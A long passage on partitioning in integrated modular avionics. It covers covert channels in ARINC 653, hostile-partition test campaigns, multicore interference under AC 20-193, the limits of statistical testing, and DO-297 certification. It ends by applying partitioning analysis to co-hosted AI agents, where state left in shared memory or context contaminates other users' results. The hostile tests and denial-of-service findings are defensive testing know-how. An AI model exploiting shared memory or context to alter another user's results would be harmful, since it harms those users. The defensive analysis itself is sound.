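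Proof of these methods has progressed more slowly. In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley, Murray and colleagues (2023) gave a machine-checked definition of time protection and proved that a generic model of an operating system satisfies it. This showed that such a proof is feasible, but it did not extend the seL4 proof to timing, because it covered the model and not seL4's C code.

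### Covert channels in ARINC 653

Formal analysis can also find faults in a standard. Zhao, Sanán, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-Based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, wrote a formal description of much of ARINC 653 and tried to prove that it prevented unauthorised flows of information. They then compared the description with the source code of the VxWorks 653, XtratuM and POK kernels. They found that the standard and the kernels contained six security flaws that could leak information.

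Queuing ports create one channel. In the earlier example, maintenance has no port for sending to the display. But if the queue of display faults is full, the kernel returns an error when the display tries to send a message. Maintenance controls whether the queue is full by reading messages or leaving them there, so it can signal one bit each time the display tries to send.

A kernel could remove this covert channel by discarding the message without returning an error code to the sender. On an aircraft, keeping the error code is usually better, because without it the display could not detect that its fault report was lost.

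Other flaws involved the identification numbers that a kernel gives to ports and processes. If partitions share one range of numbers, one partition's activity can affect which numbers another receives. A safety analyst should also check whether a faulty partition could use up all the numbers.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about software relies on the hardware behaving as its manual describes. If a design error makes a processor ignore write permissions after a rare sequence of instructions, the access policy fails even though the proof contains no mistake. Manufacturers publish lists of known errors, called errata, and engineers have to check each one against the assumptions of the proof, but they cannot do this for errors that nobody has discovered. Krodel reported that complete verification of complex electronic components is very difficult at best and may be impossible.

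Configuration data can also make an assumption false. Because the theorem applies only when the data meets its conditions, the integrator has to check every new version of the configuration file. Programs like the overlap checkers described earlier can do part of this check with much less work than a new proof.

Resources missing from the model are harder to find, because the proof gives no sign of them. An analyst can look for them by checking whether the model includes the resource in each row of the worked table. Di Vito's model includes main memory and assumes a correct configuration. It does not include timing, so it cannot represent the cache delay or a changed clock. He outlined how to add external devices that several applications share, but did not add them. In the model, every change to memory results from a command in the list, so a disk controller that copies data on its own is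 also missing unless someone adds its transfers. Those three rows need other evidence, even on a platform that fully satisfies the theorem.

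## Testing one hosted application against another

To test partitioning, engineers run a deliberately faulty application (the hostile partition) beside a healthy one (the victim) and measure whether the victim's outputs or timing change. When both share one processor core (a unit that executes its own stream of instructions), they take turns, and testers can try most of the ways one could disturb the other. Many newer processors have several cores, so the two applications can run at the same time and compete for memory, which makes the worst case much harder to find.

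### Preparing the campaign

Krodel and Romanski divide the early integration of an IMA system into three stages, in which engineers put the operating system on the hardware, add one application, and then add the others. Hostile tests can follow the same order. The platform supplier can run them in the first stage, with a small test program as the victim. The system integrator repeats them with the real applications, because the outcome also depends on the schedule, the memory tables and the port connections.

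Tests should use the configuration that will fly. When testers leave a neighbouring partition empty, they keep its time windows in the schedule, because removing them would change when the application being checked for interference starts.

The victim should also receive the same inputs in every run. If the victim is the display, testers replay a recorded series of altitudes, and a stub replays the routes that flight management would have sent. Otherwise the display's picture would differ between runs because its inputs differed, and testers could not tell whether the other application had also affected it.

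Testers record the victim's outputs, its latency (the delay from an input to the matching output) and its jitter, here the difference between the longest and shortest latency. A separate recorder with its own clock should take these measurements, because if the hostile partition disturbed the platform's clock, times taken with that clock could hide the fault.

### What the hostile partition does

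The hostile partition first tries to write to the first and last byte of every memory block it may not change, including the victim's data and the kernel's. Each attempt should cause a trap, followed by the response that the integrator chose for that error. The partition then tries to write indirectly, by calling a kernel service that returns a result and giving it an address in the victim's memory for that result. The kernel has to check the address itself, because it runs in supervisor mode and the MMU may allow it a write that the application would be refused.

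The next tests make an application overrun its partition's time window. The simplest uses an endless loop. A DMA transfer that continues after the window ends, an example from Rapita Systems, is a more demanding test because its effect depends on exactly when it starts. A tester might run it 100 times, starting the transfer 10 microseconds later each time, to cover the last millisecond of the window.

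The hostile partition floods the ports by sending the largest permitted messages as fast as it can, trying to send oversized ones, and no longer reading the queues that the victim writes to. The last attack also tests the victim, which should not wait indefinitely for space in a full queue.

Finally, the hostile partition creates processes, buffers and other kernel objects until the kernel rejects further requests. The testers should then restart the victim, because many applications request all their kernel objects at start-up. A victim that is already running may show no harm but then fail to restart.

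Designers can make some of these attacks impossible. In the project that Krodel followed, the developer had removed dynamic memory allocation from the operating system, so several planned exhaustion tests no longer applied. A table also listed which partitions could use which device drivers, and the ordinary requirement tests already included attempts to use illegal addresses. Krodel said this partly explained why the separate stress tests found so little, and suggested that a stress test plan might be more useful for an operating system developed without DO-178B. He also recommended extending stress tests beyond the operating system, to queue overflows, starvation and every application process.

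A campaign also needs a run that should fail. The testers can give the hostile partition write access to the altitude and check that the comparison reports wrong outputs. Without such a run, repeated passes may only mean that the recorder was not working.

### The victim with absent, normal and hostile neighbours

The testers run the victim with its neighbours absent, then with the normal applications, and then with the hostile partition, one attack at a time. Suppose the display produces an output every 50 milliseconds. These might be the pass criteria:

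- The output values and their order are the same in every run.
- No latency exceeds 20 ms, and jitter is at most 1 ms.
- Every forbidden action produces the response in the configuration table, and that response stops or restarts only the hostile partition.
- For strict protection, the longest latency and the jitter also stay within 0.05 ms, the measurement error, of their values with the neighbours absent.

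The results below are invented for illustration. Each run lasts one hour and produces 72,000 outputs, and the platform responds correctly to every forbidden action.

| Neighbours | Wrong outputs | Longest latency (ms) | Jitter (ms) | Safe protection | Strict protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 12.10 | 0.20 | Pass | Baseline |
| Normal | 0 | 12.30 | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |
| Hostile: forbidden writes | 0 | 12.12 | 0.22 | Pass | Pass |
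| Hostile: endless loop | 0 | 12.11 | 0.21 | Pass | Pass |
| Hostile: port flood | 0 | 12.45 | 0.55 | Pass | Fail |
| Hostile: kernel objects exhausted | 0 | 12.13 | 0.23 | Pass | Pass |
| Hostile: late disk transfer | 0 | 14.60 | 2.70 | Fail | Fail |

The normal applications delay the display more than the endless loop does, because they replace more of the display's cached data. The campaign therefore needs the normal run, and the hostile partition should include programs that use a lot of memory as well as ones that misbehave.

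The late disk transfer fails on jitter, although its longest latency is well within the limit. If the integrator fixes this by blocking access to the disk controller near the end of each window, the testers must also repeat the other runs, because the change affects every partition that uses the disk.

When a hostile partition sends wrong values in valid messages, testers have to check that the display rejects those values as its requirements specify. They cannot require the display's outputs to match the baseline, because the outputs may legitimately change.

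### Several cores at once

In a typical multicore processor, each core has a small private cache. All the cores share a larger cache, an interconnect (the internal network that carries their requests) and one or more memory controllers, which pass the requests to the memory chips. If the maintenance application and the display run on the same core, the maintenance application can leave the cache in a bad state for the display, but it can't use the cache during the display's window. If they run on different cores, it can replace the display's data in the shared cache while the display is running, and its requests may be ahead of the display's in every queue.

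Suppose the display takes 12 ms to produce an output, with 9 ms spent calculating and 3 ms waiting for memory. If each of three other cores always has one request ahead of the display's, every memory access takes four times as long. The waiting time rises to 12 ms and the total to 21 ms, which exceeds the 20 ms limit. This can happen even when all four applications are working correctly and staying within their own memory and time windows.

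The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), uses the term "interference channel" for a platform property that may cause such effects. It warns that the interconnect can also change the order in which requests take effect. An application might then calculate with different data, which is worse than calculating late.

A fixed schedule does not prevent this, because windows on different cores overlap in time. Rapita Systems says that ARINC 653 scheduling is enough to isolate partitions on a single core but not on several. In a joint article with Wind River, it called single-core partitioning "largely a solved problem" and multicore partitioning much more difficult. Both companies sell products for multicore partitioning, but the certification authorities describe the same risk.

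Some interference channels don't involve memory. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Intel's Management Engine, a controller inside the processor. When the processor gets dangerously hot, this controller can slow down one core or the whole processor without involving any software. A maintenance application that kept its core busy for an hour could therefore slow the display on another core, and a ten-minute test in a cool laboratory would not reveal the problem.

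### Measured slowdowns

Giving each core its own part of the shared cache stops cores from replacing each other's data, but they can still slow each other down. *Taming Non-blocking Caches to Improve Isolation in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Valsan, Yun and Farshchi, 2016) reports tests of this partitioning on commercial processors. On one of them, competition from other cores still made a program take up to 21 times as long. The cause was a small set of registers that the cache uses to track requests waiting for main memory. The cores still share these registers when the cache's storage is divided. Once requests from other cores have filled them, the program has to wait, even for data already in its own core's part of the cache.

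Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, wrote programs designed to delay another program as much as possible. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a four-core computer, these attacks made a victim program running on its own core take more than 300 times as long, whether or not the shared cache was partitioned. The bottleneck was a buffer that holds data on its way from the cache to main memory.

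The researchers obtained both figures on general-purpose processors, using programs designed to compete for memory, so neither is an estimate for an aircraft. An application that spends most of its time calculating would slow down far less. But the results show that a modest safety margin cannot replace an analysis of interference. A slowdown of 21 times would turn the display's 12 ms into 252 ms, and no integrator would add a margin that large without a specific reason. The results also show that a protection can work as intended and still leave the largest delay in place, because the delay came from a part of the cache that most users of the processor never need to know about.

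### From CAST-32A to AC 20-193

According to Sharp and colleagues, IBM introduced the first multicore processor in 2001, and aircraft began using such processors about 20 years later. DO-178C was little help because it addresses software that runs on one core at a time. Suppliers wanted multicore processors for their performance and because many single-core processors were likely to become obsolete.

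CAST published a paper on the subject, CAST-32, in 2014 and a revision, CAST-32A, in 2016. The revision set out objectives for applicants and the reasons for each. The group has been inactive since October 2016, and the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page no longer links to its papers. EASA issued official guidance, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*, in 2022, and the FAA followed with its circular in 2024. The two texts are nearly identical and keep CAST-32A's objectives, with shorter explanations.

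The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and at least one application, or the processor itself, is at Level A, B or C. It exempts lockstep cores, which run the same software on the same inputs so that the system can compare their outputs. CAST explained that this comparison would reveal if one lockstep core delayed or disturbed another. The guidance also exempts cores connected only by ordinary avionics data buses.

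An applicant's work under the guidance follows roughly this order:

1. Fix the processor's settings, including which cores are active, how fast they run, how they share the cache and whether energy-saving features can change any of this in flight.
2. Identify the interference channels.
3. Choose a way to prevent or limit the interference through each channel, and verify that it works.
4. Allocate the processor's resources to the applications, and show that their combined worst-case demand does not exceed what is available.
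5. Verify that every application works correctly and finishes in time when all the software is running.
6. Test the intended exchanges of data between applications, including those between different cores.
7. Identify failures that may occur inside the processor, and provide a way to detect and contain them.

All of these steps apply at Levels A and B. At Level C, applicants can omit steps 4 and 7. They can also omit steps 2 and 3 if every application is at Level C or below and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning. If they omit steps 2 and 3, they may no longer test applications separately.

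Step 2 resembles the table of shared resources from partitioning analysis, except that many of the resources are hidden inside the processor. Sharp and colleagues expect that applicants will often need a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer to get enough detail, and that the people assessing the evidence may need one too. Even then, the processor may contain functions that nobody has documented. The guidance lets applicants take no action on a channel if it cannot affect the applications in the final configuration. Sharp and colleagues advise caution and want a justification for each such channel, because undocumented functions might allow it to affect the applications.

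Settings can also change after the analysis. Processor manufacturers responded to the Spectre security flaw with a microcode update that significantly slowed processing. An update like that could invalidate every timing measurement without any change to the aircraft's software.

### Establishing a worst-case execution time

Step 5 depends on each application's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take to do its work. The guidance requires applicants who have not dealt with the interference to determine this time by analysis and confirm it by testing on the real processor with all the software running. It warns that a simulation is less likely to reveal errors, because the interference comes from proprietary mechanisms that the simulation may not reproduce.

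Normal applications running together may never all make their heaviest demands at once, so testers replace them with programs that put an extreme load on a shared resource, which Sharp and colleagues call "demonic" software. In an invented example, the display takes at most 12.1 ms alone, 13.5 ms beside the normal applications and 17 ms when every other core runs a program that constantly writes to memory. Adding a 20 per cent margin for cases the testers missed raises the estimate to 20.4 ms. This is over the limit, so the integrator has to reduce the interference or give the display less to do.

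The size of the margin is a judgement, because nobody knows how far 17 ms is from the true worst case. Sharp and colleagues suggest considering a probabilistic estimate, a time that the application will exceed only with a specified small probability. This expresses the uncertainty more clearly, but it still depends on measurements that represent what will happen in flight.

The number of combinations is also a problem. With four demonic programs and the option of leaving a core idle, three neighbouring cores have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, even before testers vary the timing. Testing only the two extremes, with every other core idle and with every other core busy, could miss the worst case, because three busy cores may delay one another and so slow the victim less than a single aggressive neighbour would. The FAA's definition of robust time partitioning mentions only these two cases. EASA's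 definition is the safer guide to testing because it also covers partitions running on one or more of the other cores.

### Testing separately or together

For robust partitioning on a multicore processor, the guidance requires both robust resource partitioning and robust time partitioning. Robust resource partitioning means that the DO-178C rule against contamination is met, no partition can use more than its share of a resource, and a failure in one partition's own hardware cannot harm the others. Robust time partitioning means that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whatever is running on the other cores. An applicant who has shown both can test each application separately, as under Rushby's Alternative Gold Standard.

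| Situation | Testing of functions | Worst-case execution time |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant has shown both kinds of robust partitioning | Each application separately | Each application separately |
| The applicant has prevented or limited the interference for some applications | Those applications separately, the rest with all software running | Separately only where the applicant has dealt with interference in timing |
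| Level C, with no interference analysis | With all software running | With all software running |

Testing "separately" means testing on the same processor, but without all the software on the other cores running at the same time. Permission to test separately doesn't remove interference within an application. If the display uses two cores, its own tasks can delay each other, and the guidance explicitly mentions this case.

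The difference in testing effort grows with the number of applications. Suppose a platform hosts 20 applications and each is updated once a year. With robust partitioning, this requires 20 separate rounds of testing a year, each by the supplier that made the change. Without it, each update may change the timing of the other 19 applications, so every round could involve the whole platform and every supplier's software. Sharp and colleagues encourage applicants to analyse interference even at Level C, where the analysis can be optional, because testing everything together makes compliance harder to show.

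Sharp and colleagues think current hardware features alone are far less likely to achieve robust time partitioning than memory separation. Applicants therefore have to combine software controls with measurements and margins, and the hostile tests become part of the evidence that time partitioning is robust. The platform supplier runs these demanding tests with artificial applications so that application suppliers don't have to test with every real one.

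Later changes to the platform can undermine that evidence. A comment on EASA's draft, published by UK CAA (2020), Britain's aviation regulator, proposed that after a modification applicants should either show that partitioning was still robust or run the tests on the real processor that they had been able to omit the first time. EASA's final notes on this objective do not include the proposal, but its reasoning still applies, because applicants are permitted to test applications separately only if the platform's partitioning is robust.

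### Reducing interference and what it costs

Flushing the cache between windows, one of the remedies for a single core, does not help against interference from an application running at the same time on another core. Partitioning the shared cache helps, but leaves each application with less of it. If four cores divide 2 megabytes equally, an application that regularly uses 800 kilobytes no longer fits in its 512-kilobyte share and must use main memory more often, even when the other three cores are idle. Sharp and colleagues mention reports of software running significantly slower after a move to a multicore processor, even with cache partitioning.

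Draft US military guidance, AA 22-01, is stricter than the civil texts. For safety-critical functions, it requires each core to have its own lowest-level cache and the higher levels to be divided between cores. Sharp and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes what may be the most serious interference channel.

A bandwidth limit restricts how often each core can use main memory. The kernel gives each core a budget of memory accesses for a short period, and a hardware counter tracks how many the core makes. When the budget runs out, the kernel pauses the core until the next period. Suppose the memory can handle at least 10,000 accesses per millisecond under the worst conditions, and four cores get 2,500 each. An application that needs 4,000 accesses in one millisecond then has to pause, even if no other core is using the memory. The kernel must base the budgets on the memory's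 guaranteed speed, which can be much lower than its normal speed, so a lot of capacity goes unused. Bechtel and Yun extended a method like this to limit writes to memory, and it protected victims from their attacks.

The integrator can also leave the other cores idle whenever a critical application runs. This removes competition between cores, although devices may still use the memory. If the display runs for 15 ms in every 50 ms on a four-core processor, leaving three cores idle wastes 45 of the 200 core-milliseconds, or 22.5 per cent. With several critical applications, the processor soon does little more work than a single core would. Turning off the other cores permanently takes the system outside the multicore guidance, but CAST still expected applicants to show that the inactive cores could not interfere.

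These methods work best together. A sensible arrangement might give each core a private part of the cache, limit the memory bandwidth of less critical applications, and reserve idle cores for the few calculations whose timing matters most. Testers then have to repeat the hostile runs with the protections active and try to exceed each limit.

### What failure-free testing can establish

Suppose a campaign runs for n hours without a failure. If every hour has the same probability of failure, p, and the hours are independent, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

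(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 hours without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 failures per 1,000 hours.

The usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one computer and 342 years on a thousand. Each row of the example table is based on one hour of testing, which is far too little. With no wrong outputs in 72,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/72,000 per output, which at 72,000 outputs per hour allows three failures every hour.

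Even these figures assume that the hours are independent and representative of real flights, so replaying one recorded flight a thousand times does not count as a thousand independent trials.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether any other statistical method could avoid the problem. One candidate was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as developers find and correct errors. Butler and Finelli found that this too would require an impractical amount of testing to reach such low rates.

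Redundancy was another candidate. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Confirming each version's failure rate would take only about 300,000 hours of testing. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so testers could not assume independence. To measure how often the versions fail together, they would have to test the combined system for as long as a single program held to the same target. Butler and Finelli concluded that no one can measure software reliability at these levels.

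A defect in a memory table is a design error that causes harm whenever a program uses the wrong address. A hostile test can find it in a second, however rarely a program uses that address in flight, so one could argue that flight hours are the wrong measure for partitioning. But hostile tests find only the errors that somebody thought to look for, and a clean result does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real applications will do what the hostile partition did.

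Structural analysis avoids the need to sample addresses. A 32-bit processor has about 4.3 billion of them, and a tester could hardly try each one in every processor state. But with blocks of 4,096 bytes, the MMU needs only about a million entries to cover them all, and a program can check every entry for overlaps. If the MMU applies the entries to every access, the conclusion holds for all addresses and for any bug in the maintenance application. Tests at the first and last byte of a block then only need to confirm that the real hardware works as the analysis assumes.

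That reasoning is much weaker for timing on a multicore processor, where the analyst may not know the order in which the interconnect serves requests or how many requests a cache can track. The analyst then has to rely on measurements, which cover only a sample of the possible timings, and add margins. The guidance therefore suggests a "safety net", a protection that is independent of the processor and designed on the assumption that part of the system will misbehave. For the display, this could be a separate timer that detects when no new output has arrived for 100 ms and switches the pilots to a standby instrument.

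## How certification accepts a partitioned platform

Authorities issue type certificates (design approvals) only for aircraft, engines and propellers, so a kernel cannot get one, however good the evidence for its partitions. Several companies produce that evidence, and one of them, the applicant, has to turn it into an argument about a particular aircraft. DO-297 divides the work into six tasks so that each company can build on what the previous one has shown. A company can skip some of the work if it holds compliance credit, which is evidence that a component has already met the corresponding objectives.

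### The six tasks

The table shows the usual division of work, based on EASA's account of the tasks and the roles that Krodel and Romanski described.

| Task | Who does it | What they hand over | Credit for the next party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Module or platform | Platform supplier | Evidence that partitioning, health monitoring and other shared services work; a user guide | Application suppliers need not verify the platform again |
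| 2. Application | Application supplier | Evidence for the application; its resource needs and timing constraints | The integrator need not repeat the application's own tests |
| 3. IMA system | System integrator | The configured platform with all its applications; evidence that they fit together | The aircraft manufacturer may justify omitting some ground or flight tests |
| 4. Aircraft integration | Aircraft manufacturer | Evidence that the installed system works with the rest of the aircraft | The authority can approve the installation |
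| 5. Change | Whoever changes a component, with everyone it affects | An analysis of the change's effects; new results for the affected parts | Evidence for the unaffected parts stands |
| 6. Reuse | Applicant for the new project | The earlier evidence, with reasons why it still applies | The authority may agree to fewer reviews |

The user guide from Task 1 sets out the platform's usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must respect, such as permitted settings and rules of use. The platform supplier guarantees the documented behaviour only when these conditions are met. In Task 2, each application supplier shows that its software meets them. In Task 3, the integrator shows that all the applications together meet them, because applications that each stay within a limit can exceed it together.

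EASA lets an applicant move objectives from one task to another if the certification plan explains where each is met. It also lets applicants integrate and verify applications independently if they can rely on platform properties such as robust partitioning, although one passage in DO-297 can be read as requiring integration with the full set of applications. This second permission is more important because partitioning would save much less testing without it.

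The guidance applies once someone adds a second application that a different team developed independently. It does not apply to a platform with a single application, which EASA treats as a federated system. The second application can therefore be the most expensive to add, because the original approval may contain no evidence about partitioning.

### Formal credit

RTCA, the American organisation that also publishes DO-178C, has not replaced the original 2005 edition of DO-297, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance and Certification Considerations*. The European equivalent is EUROCAE's ED-124, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development, Guidance and Certification Consideration* (2007). EASA's online rules still include AMC 20-170 as issued in 2018. The FAA's 2026 draft would cancel the agency's 2013 circular but still builds on the 2005 edition of DO-297.

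The documents differ over how much certification credit a supplier can carry from one project to the next. DO-297 proposed a letter of acceptance, in which the authority would confirm that a component had met its objectives. The FAA's 2013 circular has a chapter on obtaining one. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Proposes Improvements to Integrated Modular Avionics Cert Process* (2015), EASA rejected such letters as "not feasible" in its system and wanted to limit credit to one aircraft type or a later modification of it.

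In 2018, EASA offered suppliers an authorisation that is independent of any aircraft. It grants these under a European technical standard order (ETSO), which sets a minimum standard for a type of equipment. There are two for IMA:

- **ETSO-C153a** covers a platform or module and gives credit for Task 1. The 2018 guidance calls it ETSO-2C153. EASA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Platform and Modules* (2020) changed the number to match the American standard, but not the requirements.
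- **ETSO-C214** covers an authorised platform together with one or more applications. A product in the "closed" class accepts no further applications and gives credit for Tasks 1, 2 and 3. A product in the "open" class can accept more, but the integrator then has to do the affected parts of Tasks 2 and 3 again.

The FAA's draft has no chapter on acceptance letters and offers formal credit through the equivalent American authorisations, so the two systems are converging. Under both, the applicant still has to show that an authorised product suits the particular aircraft.

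### Adding an application

In the earlier example schedule, applications A, B and C use 140 ms of every 200 ms. Suppose their platform has an open-class authorisation, and a new supplier wants to add a fuel monitor at Level B that needs 10 ms every 100 ms. The integrator can place it at 35–45 ms and 135–145 ms, when the processor is idle. The load rises from 70 to 80 per cent, and none of the existing windows moves.

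The supplier starts with the user guide. Suppose the usage domain includes these conditions:

- A partition uses at most 8 megabytes of memory.
- A partition starts no device transfer in the last 1 ms of its window.
- All partitions together send at most 500 messages per major frame.

The fuel monitor needs 3 megabytes, and its supplier can show by analysis and test that it starts no late transfers. The third condition causes a problem, because the existing applications send 460 messages per frame and the fuel monitor would add 60, for a total of 520. The supplier could not have discovered this alone, because it has no reason to know how many messages the other applications send. The integrator discovers it in Task 3.

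Normally the new application has to change. If its supplier combines some of the readings so that it sends only 40 messages, the total is exactly 500 and the platform's evidence remains valid. The platform supplier could instead raise the limit, but that is a change to the platform under Task 5. Somebody would have to establish how the extra messages affect the kernel's timing, which A, B and C all depend on.

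EASA says the applicant for such an addition should show, in particular, that the addition does not impair resource allocation, partitioning or health monitoring. The table applies this to the example.

| Evidence | Does it stand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and analysis of the kernel and its partitions | Yes | The platform has not changed, and all applications respect the usage domain |
| Functional tests of A, B and C | Yes, except where they exchange data with the fuel monitor | Robust partitioning rules out other effects |
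| Timing tests of A, B and C | Only if their windows allow for a full cache reload | The fuel monitor replaces cached data during times that used to be idle |
| Checks of the configuration table | No | A new entry could overlap an old one |
| Health monitor responses | Partly | Testers have to check the new entries and confirm that a fault in the fuel monitor does not stop A, B or C |
| Assessment of known platform defects | No | A defect that A, B and C never encounter may affect the fuel monitor |
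| Temperature tests of the computer | Only if they cover the higher load | A busier processor may produce more heat |
| Safety assessment for loss of the computer | No | Its failure now also removes the fuel monitor |

The fuel monitor also needs all the usual Level B evidence, and Task 4 has to show that it works with the aircraft's real fuel sensors and crew alerts.

DO-297 calls a system composable if adding an application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. The timing row shows how this can fail even when every partition behaves correctly. If only A had run since 135 ms when the integrator tested C in its short window at 165 ms, C may be slower now that the fuel monitor runs in the slot that was empty. The old result was accurate only for the platform with that slot empty. To avoid this, the integrator can fill any spare windows during the original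 tests with programs that disturb the cache.

### Why ARINC 653 conformance is not enough

The passage from ARINC 653 that Rapita Systems quotes, mentioned earlier, warns against trying to shorten Task 1 by showing that an operating system conforms to the standard. The certification documents are consistent with this warning. The table of supporting documents in AMC 20-170 includes standards for software, hardware, safety assessment and tools, but not ARINC 653. The table in the FAA's draft also omits it.

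ARINC 653 specifies an interface, setting the parameters, result and error codes for each service so that an application written for one conforming operating system can run on another. A conformance test calls the services and compares the responses with the standard. Suppose a test creates a port, sends a message of the maximum size and then tries to send one that is a byte too long. The operating system passes if it delivers the first and returns the correct error for the second. But if the kernel copies the oversized message into its buffer before checking the length, the extra byte may overwrite another partition's data, and the operating system would still pass because it returns the same error code.

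The authorities require much more than passing conformance tests. EASA and the FAA's draft both define robust partitioning as a means of assuring the intended isolation "in all circumstances", including hardware failures, design errors and anomalous behaviour. Conformance tests mostly check that the operating system responds correctly when the hardware works, and do not cover the integrator's memory table, the cache or a disk controller that writes to memory by itself.

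According to Krodel and Romanski, ARINC 653 is also intended for federated avionics, so an operating system can conform to it on a computer that runs only one application and has nothing to partition. Partitioning doesn't require conformance either. Honeywell developed the 777's operating system before ARINC 653 existed, and Krodel and Romanski treated the standard as only one possible approach to IMA.

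Conformance still helps with certification because it gives application suppliers a stable, well-understood interface, which makes misunderstandings less likely. A supplier can also use the conformance tests as part of the evidence that the services work, but the evidence for isolation has to come from partitioning analysis and hostile tests on the actual hardware.

### How the argument goes wrong

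Configuration is a weak point because the integrator changes it for every aircraft, long after the platform supplier has finished testing. EASA therefore treats configuration data like other software and gives it the same assurance level as the component that uses it. If the kernel uses a memory table to protect a Level A display, the whole table is Level A data, including any entry for a Level D maintenance application.

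Tools that write these tables can introduce errors that later tests may not reveal. If a tool could introduce or miss an error that nothing else would catch, EASA requires the developer to qualify it, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For a Level A component, a tool that generates configuration data needs TQL-1. A tool that only checks the data needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the applicant uses its result to justify skipping other work. An independent checker like the ones described earlier can save a lot of work, because the generator may then need no qualification.

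Undocumented hardware behaviour undermines Task 1, because the platform supplier can write usage conditions only for behaviour it knows about. The interference channels of multicore processors are the hardest example. Documented functions that the aircraft does not use can also cause trouble. For example, EASA expects the applicant to disable an unneeded second network controller or show that it cannot interfere with the functions in use. The applicant can do neither if the processor's manual does not mention the controller.

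Assumptions can also get lost between suppliers. Krodel and Romanski's commitments are supposed to prevent this, but each one has to reach the right person at the right time. For example, suppliers often deliver software with known defects. Suppose the platform supplier discovers that the kernel can lose a message if a queue is exactly full, and A, B and C work around this by leaving one place empty. If the workaround is only in an email to their developers, the supplier of the fuel monitor will not know about it. EASA wants such workarounds in the user guide, with evidence that they work and that every application has applied them correctly. It also wants each defect in a shared service assessed for every aircraft function that uses the service.

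Assumptions are more likely to become false when a platform is reused on another aircraft. *Pitfalls of Designing, Developing, and Maintaining Modular Avionics Systems* (Reeve, 2024) lists changes that can prevent earlier evidence from being accepted, such as newer regulations, a different environment, new interfaces, a higher software level, different development tools, and the use of options that the first customer had switched off. Each new customer has to analyse these changes, even if the platform itself is identical. Reeve has approved avionics software and hardware as an FAA designee since 1998.

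### What partitioning does not cover

Partitioning does not check whether a message is true. Suppose the fuel monitor sends the quantity in litres, but the display expects US gallons. When the tanks contain 10,000 litres, or about 2,640 gallons, the display shows 10,000 gallons. No partition has violated any rule, because the message has the right size and arrives on time through the right port. If the tanks can hold 12,000 gallons, the message also passes the display's range check, and the crew believe they have almost four times as much fuel as they do.

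To catch such an error, the aircraft needs another source of information. The display could subtract the fuel that the engines' flow meters have recorded from the quantity loaded before departure. During the safety assessment of the fuel function, engineers decide whether the display needs this check. AMC 20-170 explicitly excludes both the development of aircraft functions and the safety assessment process, which have their own guidance. An aircraft can therefore have a complete and correct DO-297 argument and still have a dangerous fuel display.

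Partitioning also does not help when the shared computer itself fails. A second computer of the same type is only a partial remedy, because some faults and design errors affect several identical modules at once, which EASA lists among its certification concerns.

Suppose each of two identical computers fails at random, on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well within the target of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. Suppose also that a design error in that type of computer stops both at once, on average once in 10 million hours. The probability of losing both in the same hour rises to about 10⁻⁷, 100 times the target. A third identical computer would not help, because the same error would stop it too. The backup needs to be a different kind of computer, such as a simple standby instrument with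 its own power supply.

### Approving parts and approving aircraft

Modular approval avoids most repeated testing, and the saving grows with the number of applications, as in the earlier example of a platform with 20. It can also improve safety, because a company that can correct one application without retesting the other 19 has less reason to delay the correction.

The present system is open to criticism because, according to EASA, there is currently no way to use credit from one aircraft's certificate in the certification of another. A platform without an ETSO authorisation may therefore have flown for years on one aircraft and still have no formal credit on the next. The new applicant can reuse the evidence, and EASA may agree to skip some software reviews, but the applicant has to assess that evidence and take full responsibility for it. The assessment may be hard to do well if the supplier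 regards its design as confidential.

Approving whole aircraft makes sense, though, because how dangerous a failure is depends on the aircraft. If the aircraft has an independent fuel gauge, failure of the fuel monitor might be classed as major, and the monitor's software could be Level C. Without that gauge, the same failure might be classed as hazardous, and the same software would have to be Level B. Approving the fuel monitor alone could not settle which level applies.

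That objection is much weaker for partitioning itself. Whether one application can overwrite another's memory depends on the kernel, the hardware and the configuration, and very little on the aircraft. It makes sense for an authority to examine the kernel once and let later applicants rely on the result, while each applicant remains responsible for the configuration and the hazards. The ETSO authorisations come close to this arrangement, provided that the usage domain includes every condition the partitions depend on.

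## What co-hosted agents share and how they interfere

Partitioning analysis starts by listing the resources that partitions share, and the same first step works for AI agents. Co-hosted agents are agents, or sessions of one agent for different users, that share a context window, memory store, tool or model server (the computers that run the language model). Sharing can lead to contamination, in which state left behind by one user or agent harmfully changes another's result. Contamination doesn't require an attacker. In one experiment, records left by well-meaning users spoiled more than half of the later answers, although the researchers had picked cases where this was likely.

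### The shared resources

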